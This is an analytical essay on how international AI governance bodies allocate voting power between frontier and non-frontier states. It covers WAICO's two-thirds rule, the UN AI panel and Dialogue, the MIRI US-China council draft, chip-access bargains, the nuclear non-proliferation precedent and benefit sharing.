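The best argument for a double majority is that neither side can use the body against the other. The sixteen non-frontier states in the council of 20 could no longer pass a decision that harmed the four frontier states more than it helped everyone else, because no frontier state would vote for it. The frontier states also couldn't use the body to cut everyone else off from powerful models. Governments would therefore have less to fear from joining.

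Separate majorities protect each group as a whole, but a state can still be outvoted within its own group. Argentina wants little regulation and Barbados wants shared rules, so one of them could easily lose a vote among non-frontier states. A frontier state can also be outvoted if its group has more than two members.

An objection that is harder to answer is that two vetoes make inaction easy. At the Multilateral Fund, inaction hurts both sides, since developing countries get no money and donors don't get the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals that they are paying for. This shared interest in acting probably explains the Fund's habit of consensus at least as well as the voting rule does. Money is also easy to divide, so members who disagree can settle on a smaller grant or a different project. It is harder to compromise on whether a company may train a particular model.

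When the two groups deadlock over AI, companies keep developing more capable systems under whatever rules their own countries have, which suits a frontier state that wants no global rules. Non-frontier states can use their veto to stop the body from harming them, but it does little against most of the harms they raised at the UN, such as cyberattacks and exclusion from the technology, because those would come from companies and governments acting outside the body.

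Simple majority voting may not solve the problem of slow decisions, because outvoted frontier states could ignore the decision or leave. A slow body that includes the frontier states should therefore be compared with a faster one without them. A slow body may be good enough for awarding grants or computing time, but it would be a poor way to respond to a dangerous model.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that rich countries accept double majorities more readily for spending than for strategy. Around 2003, Germany proposed a double majority at the World Bank for decisions on projects and staffing, but would have kept weighted voting for finance and strategy. Other governments showed little enthusiasm even for this limited version. Jakobeit, whose paper the German development ministry had commissioned, suggested a two-year trial because a permanent change would need 85% of the Bank's votes,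 and the United States, with over 16%, could block it.

Drafters can keep both vetoes and still change what happens in a deadlock, as the seabed agreement does for mining plans. Under the text reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, when the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council doesn't decide in time, the plan counts as approved. If everyone votes, two members of a four-member chamber can block a rejection, because the other two are not a majority.

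An AI treaty could apply the same procedure to safety limits. A technical commission would recommend, say, that nobody train a certain kind of model, and the limit would take effect unless majorities of both groups rejected it. Either group could keep a limit in force, so a deadlock would favor caution. As with rulings at the World Trade Organization, the two groups would then fight over who sat on the commission. Frontier states would also have to accept this default when they signed the treaty, and they currently have little reason to. Industrial countries accepted the seabed version more easily because it favored the companies that wanted to mine.

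## Equal votes and consensus

The AI bodies that governments have set up give each member one vote, without voting chambers or separate majorities, and members try to reach consensus so that they don't have to vote. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, has a rule of this kind, and much of the UN works this way in practice. Barbados has the same formal right to object as the United States, but objecting has far more serious consequences for some states than for others.

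### Before the gavel

Delegates do most of the negotiating before the chair asks them to agree. The chair or a sponsoring country circulates a draft, delegates put brackets around the words they dispute, and small groups meet to decide whether to keep or delete those words. The chair brings the text to the full meeting only when she expects no objections. A government that has reservations but does not object can then state how it interprets the text.

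This gives the chair considerable power. The chair decides whose wording goes into the draft, when to ask for objections, and occasionally whether an objection counts. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia objected to the final agreement, alone and in public. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who was presiding, declared it adopted anyway and said that consensus didn't give one country a veto. A chair would be unlikely to overrule the United States or China in this way.

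A small state that objects also has to consider the consequences, because it may need aid, loans or trade from the countries it is blocking, and they know which state objected. Voting no along with thirty others attracts much less attention. So although consensus formally gives every member a veto, using it is riskier for a weak state than for a strong one.

### The climate talks in Antalya

The UN climate conferences have run on consensus for 31 years, mostly by default. The draft rules for the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed this, according to the Express Tribune's *How consensus became a veto on climate action* (2026). Members have still not agreed on a voting rule, so the rules remain a draft and the conference decides by consensus.

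Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the history of the talks, told the newspaper that a decision can only be as strong as the least ambitious countries will accept. By her account, Saudi Arabia held up any discussion of aviation for two decades, until the UN's civil aviation agency made some progress. The conference's formal decisions didn't deal with fossil fuels until 2023.

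Even that step was in doubt in November 2026, when the governments met in Antalya, Türkiye. The Caribbean diplomat Ronald Sanders wrote in *Why Consensus Does Not Always Serve Small Countries* (The Voice St. Lucia, 2026) that a revised negotiating text of 19 November left out fossil fuels. He added that governments had pledged only about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund by 18 November, compared with $135 million at the previous conference. The voting rule explains little of the shortfall in pledges, because no country needs the others' consent to make one.

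Sanders accepts that consensus gives small states a voice they would never get from their size alone, but he objects to the delay. If a conference fails, a rich country can pay for its own sea walls, while one more hurricane could destroy much of a Caribbean island's infrastructure and leave it in debt for generations. Countries that urgently need an agreement have to settle for weaker terms. The United States can likewise wait far more easily than Barbados for an agreement on AI.

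Depledge adds that even a rich oil exporter can't block for long without support from other states. She thinks Saudi Arabia probably could not have kept obstructing if China and India had completely opposed its position, but they have their own worries about new climate obligations. In Cancún, no other state backed Bolivia.

The defenders of consensus include China and India as well as the oil exporters. They argue that majority voting would let some countries impose obligations on others that never agreed to them. They also fear that developed countries would use a majority to rewrite the distinction between what rich and poor countries owe. This fear is strange, because developed countries are a small minority of the nearly 200 parties and would need dozens of developing countries to reach two thirds. Perhaps the real worry is that small islands might well join them. The same governments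 make a better argument that a country is less likely to carry out a decision it has formally objected to. This argument applies fully to AI, because the laboratories are in the states most likely to be outvoted.

### Export controls and Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement shows what the other members can do when one of them blocks a decision. Its 42 member states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, including some chips and the machines that make them. They agree on common lists, which each government then writes into its own law. Any change to the lists needs consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block it. China is not a member.

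After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked many of the updates, a practice that Wasil and colleagues warned about in their study of agreements on dual-use technology. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, so other members acted outside it. By late 2024 the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and several others had added closely matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment to their national lists. The United States also waived some of its licence requirements for countries that had adopted similar controls.

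Russia's veto therefore kept the arrangement from acting, though its members could still act on their own. Russia had little to lose by blocking, since it was already under heavy sanctions and had little goodwill left.

Copying this approach for AI raises two concerns. The other members could bypass Russia because they included the countries that make the equipment. If the United States blocked a decision about frontier models, the remaining members would have nothing comparable to control. The workaround also excluded Argentina, Mexico and South Africa. As members of the arrangement, they could have objected to a list they disliked, but they had no such right when a handful of technology producers settled the new controls among themselves. When consensus is blocked, non-frontier states can therefore lose the equal say it was supposed to give them.

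### WAICO

WAICO has the fallback that the climate talks never adopted. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) counts 29 signatory states. Ishaq Dar, the Pakistani foreign minister who warned the Security Council about gatekeeping two months later, also signed.

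Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are mostly those of a club for cooperation:

- matching members that need AI products or services with members that supply them
- building members' capacity to develop and use AI
- aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
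- encouraging joint research and open-source development
- promoting global AI governance in step with the UN's own work

The agreement doesn't list inspections, licences or limits on training among these functions. WAICO has two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chair at its annual plenary session, taking fair regional balance into account. Any state may apply to join, and the Council admits new members.

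Eight more countries had joined by the time SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, listed the membership in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Five of them (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Of the 37 states listed, 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Neither India nor any G7 country is on the list.

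The 37 countries have about 40% of the world's people, though SESEC cites a Chinese estimate of nearly half. China accounts for over two fifths of their combined population but has one vote, the same as Dominica, which has some 70,000 inhabitants.

By November there were 38 founding members. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reported from a Foreign Ministry briefing that China's legislature had ratified the agreement. The ministry said China was taking the lead as initiator and host, which suggests that it was the first to ratify. The agreement enters into force with three ratifications, so if China was first, two more were needed.

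### How many votes carry a decision

The Council must first try for consensus. If it can't reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two thirds of the members present and voting support it. The *quorum*, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, is two thirds of all members.

The table shows what the rule requires for different numbers of members. The middle columns assume that everyone who attends votes yes or no.

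| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if everyone attends | Smallest blocking minority if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says 13 votes could carry a decision with 29 members, but 13 of 20 is 65%, just short of two thirds. He also worries that with three members a single vote could carry a decision. That can happen only if two members attend and one abstains, because if both vote, both have to agree.

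His wider worry about WAICO's early days is reasonable. WAICO could start work once three states have ratified the agreement, and any two of them could then decide everything while the other 35 founders are still taking it through their parliaments. The first decisions are likely to include the rules of procedure and the scale of dues, and states that ratify later would have to accept them or win enough votes to change them.

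Abstentions further reduce the number of votes needed to pass a decision. At the UN, a member that abstains counts as present but not as voting, and WAICO will presumably copy this rule. Suppose 26 of the 38 members attend and ten abstain. Sixteen votes remain, so 11 are enough to pass the decision. If twenty abstain, four votes can decide for all 38 members. States that abstain to stay out of a dispute therefore leave the decision to the few that care most about it.

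Staying away has the opposite effect. If 13 of the 38 don't attend, the remaining 25 are too few for a quorum. A group large enough to block a vote at a full meeting can get the same result by not sending its delegates.

### What China can do with one vote

China is the only member of WAICO that clearly counts as a frontier state, and it has no formal veto. Like any member, it can object while the members seek consensus. After that, 26 of the other 37 members can outvote it, and it needs 12 allies to block them. By the blocking test, WAICO's non-frontier states can pass anything without China, which gives them more power than they would have in the Security Council or any weighted system discussed so far.

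China most likely offered these terms because WAICO, at least for now, can't do much that would hurt China. WAICO has no power over Chinese laboratories, and most countries that strongly object to Chinese leadership haven't joined. China, meanwhile, has other ways to get what it wants. Magliveras thinks the Council could one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and China's lack of a veto would then begin to matter.

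One is to host the organisation. Staff and delegates need visas to reach Shanghai, and a host can refuse or delay them. The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, missed the UN's high-level week in New York in September 2026 for the second year running because of American restrictions. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) called this an abuse of the host country's position. China will soon face similar decisions as a host. A headquarters in Shanghai also makes it easier to recruit Chinese staff, and secretariat staff write many of the first drafts.

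WAICO's Council will set each member's dues on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. Magliveras describes ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Under UPU rules, a member can ask to move to a lower class. Votes don't depend on dues, so a poor member loses no formal power by paying little. But if most members choose low classes, WAICO will need other income. The agreement allows contributions from governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves them and they don't distort the organisation's purposes. The Council would find it hard to refuse Chinese money if it would otherwise have to close a training programme.

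China's strongest source of influence is probably what it supplies to other members. A ministry that runs its services on Chinese models and sends its engineers to Shanghai for training will hesitate to vote against China. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* listed training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among the attractions of the original proposal. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards.

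This dependence has limits. A country that has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if China dislikes how the country votes, although it may still need chips, updates and help. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia can also buy from American companies. WAICO gives non-frontier states enough votes to overrule China, but they quite possibly have too little reason to try.

### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

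In August 2025, the General Assembly created two AI bodies that have no power to bind governments: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. After the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres put forward a list, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

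The Assembly's rules allow the panel at most two members of any one nationality. The United States and China, the two leading frontier states, each have two, which together make up a tenth of the panel. The panel writes an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can say what the evidence suggests but can't recommend a particular policy. In the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technology. A trustworthy summary of the evidence would be useful to a small government that can't test a model itself.

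The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss AI rules. Participants don't vote on policy. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, preside and write a summary. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, produced a summary but no negotiated agreement or obligations. Magliveras harshly criticizes both bodies because he thinks that AI needs binding global rules and that neither body can lead to them.

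### Why balance is easier when nothing binds

Few states need a veto in bodies this weak. A frontier state can ignore the panel's report if it dislikes it, and being outvoted will not expose it to inspections. Non-frontier states can therefore have equal seats without alarming the countries whose cooperation they need. Consensus protects a state by letting it block a decision, while a non-binding decision protects it by leaving it free not to comply. Having one of these protections, or a substitute, matters much more than having both.

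Even this didn't satisfy the United States, which asked for the recorded vote in February and, according to the United Nations record, called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach". Its representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to a report carried by The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. The panel has no authority, but the objection has some basis, because a scientific report can become the basis for later rules, and a government that expects to oppose those rules may prefer to oppose the report. Still, the panel went ahead with two Americans on it, whereas a body that needed access to American laboratories could not have worked if the United States had refused.

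This balance is easy to strike, but it disadvantages non-frontier states because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can provide the access to technology, shared control and protection from harm they asked for.

### The vote of 79 to 57

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a resolution, drafted by Russia, on these same two bodies. The committee handles economic questions, and every UN member has one vote in it. The resolution took stock of the bodies' first year, affirmed the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, and called for technology transfer, help with capacity and stronger "digital sovereignty". EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), summarising the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets give 42. The Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

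The two frontier states took opposite sides:

| | Position | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text favored particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and pre-empted a separate UN process |
| United Kingdom | Against | It had no consensus behind it |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
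| Japan, Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland | Against | |
| China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Qatar | In favor | |
| Mexico | In favor | But asked others to respect the two bodies' mandates |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue |

*В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, is the source for the names of China, India and the four others in their row. It also names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

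Russia and its critics disagree about what caused the dispute. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that other states had accused the drafters of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages. He told the state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology and development aid.

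Both accounts are probably partly true. Open-source technology suits Chinese companies better than the American ones that sell access to their models, and many of the objectors would have distrusted almost anything drafted in Moscow. Although the summary binds nobody, governments complained about selective quoting and thought its wording worth contesting, because a phrase that gets into one resolution tends to reappear in the next.

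If the United States and China are the frontier states, non-frontier states cast 56 of the 57 no votes and 78 of the 79 yes votes, so the vote was not a contest between the two groups. The 118 countries that the UN's advisory body found outside every major AI initiative could in theory have produced a 97-vote majority by themselves. In its text, Russia promised developing countries much of what they had been asking for, but it got only 79 votes from the entire membership.

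Committee decisions need only a simple majority of those voting, so 79 votes out of 136 were enough, though they came from 41% of the UN's members. The abstentions decided the outcome, because the text would have failed by 25 votes if the 47 abstainers had voted no. The actual vote would also have fallen short under WAICO's fallback rule, which requires two thirds of the votes, or 91 of 136.

A year earlier the same committee had passed a text on information technology and development by 174 votes to two, with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). The two texts didn't cover exactly the same subject, so the comparison proves little by itself, but the difference in sponsors may matter. A vice-chair of the committee put forward the 2025 text, whereas a single country and its supporters put forward the 2026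 one. When a neutral chair drafts a text, the slow search for wording that everyone can accept may win dozens more votes than a majority requires, but leave in less of what Russia's supporters wanted.

Zambia, a founding member of WAICO, abstained rather than follow China on this vote. It complained that nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. They will have the same right to speak there as the United States, but they can use it only if they can afford to send someone.

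## Control by the frontier states in exchange for benefits

Zambia's complaint suggests a possible trade. A government that can't afford to use its right to speak might give up some of that right in return for money, computing power or protection. The frontier states would then make the rules, and the other members would accept them. Members without votes couldn't block anything, so they would depend on the frontier states to deliver the benefits and keep delivering them.

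### A council of the United States and China

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published the most detailed plan of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft calls on governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people until someone knows how to build it safely. Two months earlier, the treaty accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book had proposed a 15-seat council. The new draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision.

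The draft would keep the book treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. These limits would apply to every member, including the two on the council.

Scher and colleagues favor the small council partly because the United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them. They also want quick decisions, and argue that an agreement can respond fastest when few parties have to approve changes to it.

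Other countries still matter to the plan. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join in exchange for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for some of those that refuse.

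The argument about speed is weakened by the fact that two rivals with a veto each can easily deadlock. The draft partly addresses this for emergencies by letting the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately. However, the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it, so either one can stop a permanent tightening.

That could matter a great deal, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take under 4 × 10^22 in three years. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, partly to prevent this. But if some of that research continues anyway, the limits will have to be lowered, and a member that prefers looser rules can block the change by withholding its consent.

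### What the other members may decide

Under Article III of the draft, members outside the council have almost no decision-making power. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, and appoints and can recall the head of the technical body. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may invite selected members from outside the council to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

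The other articles give ordinary members a few rights. They can:

- request an inspection of a suspected site, which goes ahead only if the council agrees unanimously
- question another member's conduct and get a reply within five days
- help choose the inspectors when they request an inspection or undergo one
- recommend amendments, which the council may ignore
- attend a review conference every three years
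- act against a superintelligence project themselves, with force as a last resort, subject to review by the council

MIRI's *Summary* adds that every member would have representatives in the division that maintains the restrictions on research. This is probably the closest thing to a share in rule-making, though either council member could veto the division's work.

The need for unanimity makes inspections uneven. The United States and China can together send inspectors to a data centre in Brazil, but nobody can send them to one in the United States without American consent. The council also can't find that the United States or China has broken the agreement unless that country agrees. The two superpowers would mostly watch each other through their intelligence services. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, so a Brazilian laboratory seeking approval for a medium-sized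 training run would have to open its code and data to a body that reports to the governments of its strongest competitors.

Scher and colleagues leave the council's membership to negotiation and say it could expand. MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the two countries. Adding a third would require an amendment, which takes effect once the existing council agrees. The new member would have its own veto and would slow decisions down, so the founders would have good reasons to refuse. They could also amend the rest of the agreement without asking its other members.

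The commentary on Article III compares this council to the nuclear regime's Board of Governors. The resemblance is slight, since most of that board's members are elected and neither superpower can veto its decisions.

The draft would place a heavy burden on the two countries that run it, which would pay the regular budget and give up frontier training that few others can do anyway. But existing models would stay in use, and American and Chinese companies own the best of them. A country without a leading model could not train one while the limits lasted, so the halt would also preserve the current ranking. Staying out would leave such a country worse off, because the draft denies non-members AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence.

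### Chips only for countries with approved rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less drastic bargain, in which a country earns the right to buy chips by regulating AI properly. An International AI Agency would write safeguards and check whether each country follows them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that passed the check. A country that failed could try again later.

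The plan needs only five suppliers to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers can't easily avoid it by stockpiling chips, because each generation goes out of date within a few years. Ordinary trade would continue, since the agreement would cover fewer than one chip in 400,000, according to an estimate by Belfield and his colleagues.

This would give suppliers outside the frontier group real power. If the Netherlands withdrew, ASML could sell its machines to countries that had failed the agency's assessment.

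Belfield expects the agency that sets the standard to grow out of cooperation between the AI safety institutes of the United States and its allies. He thinks it would probably leave out China. He admits that critics could call the agreement arrogant and unfair, that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it, and that it could increase tension with China. He replies that the United States restricts chip exports anyway, and that his plan would at least show countries how to qualify.

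That reply assumes that the United States will keep its controls and wants to exchange chips for safety rules. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi, if they met security and reporting conditions. A month later, President Trump said Nvidia could sell a somewhat older chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The United States is clearly willing to bargain with chips, but in these deals it asked for security promises and money and didn't require the buyers' countries to regulate frontier AI.

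Checking how buyers use the chips is also harder than counting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Belfield's plan and several others depend on technology that isn't ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

### Certified countries and open markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes access to markets as the main incentive. An International AI Organization would certify each country's regulation of AI rather than individual companies. Participating countries would then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

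Aviation already works similarly. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can bar the airlines of a country that doesn't. Trager and colleagues suggest going further by requiring each country to write trade restrictions on violators into its own law before it can be certified. Normally governments have to agree to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the cost to others. If the restrictions were already law, governments would have to act to prevent the punishment.

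National regulators would inspect companies, so American officials would inspect American laboratories and trade secrets would stay in the country. A country that couldn't afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, and could also get help meeting the standards. For example, after an aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States came to train its staff.

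This arrangement is practical, but strong countries would inspect their own companies while outsiders inspect companies in weaker countries. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that nobody would trust a lift as much if the building's owner had inspected it. They use the comparison to explain why a small country might want outside monitoring. The comparison applies at least as well to the United States and China, although the organisation would still assess their regulators.

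The plan doesn't have to leave all the decisions to frontier states. The organisation would develop its standards with companies and national regulators. Trager and colleagues want frontier states, non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society on its board, perhaps with places reserved for the countries most advanced in AI. But they don't specify the number of seats or the voting rule, which determine who has a veto.

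| | Who sets the standard | Who can block a change | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China draft | The council of two | The United States or China | AI chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | An agency, probably of US allies | Depends on the agency's rules | Advanced AI chips |
| Certification of countries | An organisation with a mixed board | Depends on the board's rules | Export markets, perhaps chips |

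Some non-frontier states could also put pressure on frontier states by restricting market access. If the United States lost its certificate, the European Union and India could close their very large markets to American AI products. That threat might well give them more influence than a seat on the board. A small country would need to join many others to have the same effect.

### The nuclear bargain

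The usual precedent for these plans is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as nuclear-weapon states. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the treaty's other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that complied with IAEA safeguards.

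Perhaps the largest benefit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for non-nuclear states was that most of their neighbors also stayed without nuclear weapons. The IAEA also helps its members with cancer treatment, crop research and nuclear power, funded largely by voluntary contributions of roughly €100 million a year. The treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers.

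In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment. Many developing countries complained that these limits broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2008 the group exempted India, which therefore received one of the treaty's main benefits without ever having joined it.

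The complaint about disarmament is more serious. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and now has about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have some. The other members can press them to disarm at a review conference every five years. The conference decides by consensus, and in May 2026 it failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia objected in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, which Iran would not accept.

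By then, negotiators had weakened the section on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the fourth draft removed or softened, including references to the urgency of disarmament and criticism of countries expanding their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear-armed states for the lack of meaningful new steps. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers it was wrong to assume that other countries would keep their side of the treaty if they neglected their own.

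The non-nuclear states once had a stronger way to apply pressure, because the treaty originally ran for 25 years and its members had to decide in 1995 whether to renew it. They extended it indefinitely. The phrases that negotiators removed or weakened in 2026 included a reminder that the extension did not entitle any state to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal bargain can survive for half a century with one side badly dissatisfied. It may be a poor guide to AI, though, because most governments did not much want nuclear weapons, whereas nearly all of them want capable AI. Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping others from getting the bomb, while the interests of the leading AI states diverge more. The MIRI draft improves on the treaty in one respect, because its leading powers accept the same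 training limits as everyone else from the start.

### What frontier states could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Governments and companies have made some commitments in each category, and several countries outside the frontier group also offer help.

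| Benefit | Example from 2025 or 2026 | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models online | A US programme to export complete packages of American AI | Yes, at once |
| Models to download | Open-weight models from Chinese companies | No |
| Computing power | US approval of up to 70,000 chips for the Gulf | Can stop sales, but installed chips usually keep working |
| Training | WAICO's planned courses | Can end the courses, but people keep their skills |
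| Money | The United Arab Emirates' promise of $1 billion for AI projects in Africa | Until it pays |
| A role in safety testing | Kenya's place in a network of government AI testers | Yes |

The sums are small by the industry's standards. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, with $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. A year later in New Delhi, António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. If a leading training run costs $1 billion in 2027, as forecast, that fund would cover three such runs.

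These are mostly development or trade offers, and the recipients didn't have to accept international safety rules to get them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes a more direct exchange. The United States would give allied countries monitored access to unreleased frontier models, and in return those countries would take steps at home to stop the spread of AI systems adapted as weapons.

Offering ordinary access to a model may not secure much cooperation. Early in 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through a developer's paid service cost about $18 a month, equal to 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen quickly since, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a good open model for free. Each open model that Chinese companies release therefore makes American offers of access less valuable. Many countries would also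 need better networks and more trained staff before they could make much use of a model.

A share of AI companies' revenue could be worth far more, but nobody has promised one to non-frontier states as a group. OpenAI came closest to a general promise when it capped investors' returns and was supposed to pass anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the company and pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks, but it decides where that money goes.

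### Why safe benefits are easy to withdraw

A member with a vote in a treaty body normally keeps it until the members amend the treaty, and can often vote on the amendment, while a benefit may depend on next year's budget or on who wins an election. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, a promise that dates from 1970. They expect potential recipients to be skeptical of new promises.

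The provider can also influence votes by threatening to withdraw a benefit, as China could with WAICO members that rely on its models. The United States could do the same at the UN, even on votes unrelated to AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that benefit-sharing is most likely to reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what recourse anyone would have if whoever controlled all AI development broke a benefit-sharing agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a member could complain to the council about another country, but that country might hold a veto there.

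The obvious remedy is to give countries something that nobody can take back, such as model weights, but this is also the most dangerous kind of access. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can shut down an online service but can't recall downloaded copies. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access can make it easier to misuse AI, for example to develop biological weapons, and that more developers at the frontier may mean more pressure to skip safety tests. They accept that the harm could outweigh the benefits.

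Frontier states therefore have a sound safety reason to keep access revocable, but non-frontier states have an equally sound reason to distrust access that can be revoked. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) tries to redistribute gains and transfer technology while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is easier for some benefits than for others. Training engineers or providing medical AI tools poses less risk than sharing a frontier model's weights, and the engineers and tools remain useful if relations worsen.

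### Paying in advance

Money avoids much of this conflict. It is hard to take back once paid, and it doesn't directly give anyone a dangerous model, although a recipient could spend it on chips. The difficulty is getting frontier states and companies to pay before they have what they want.

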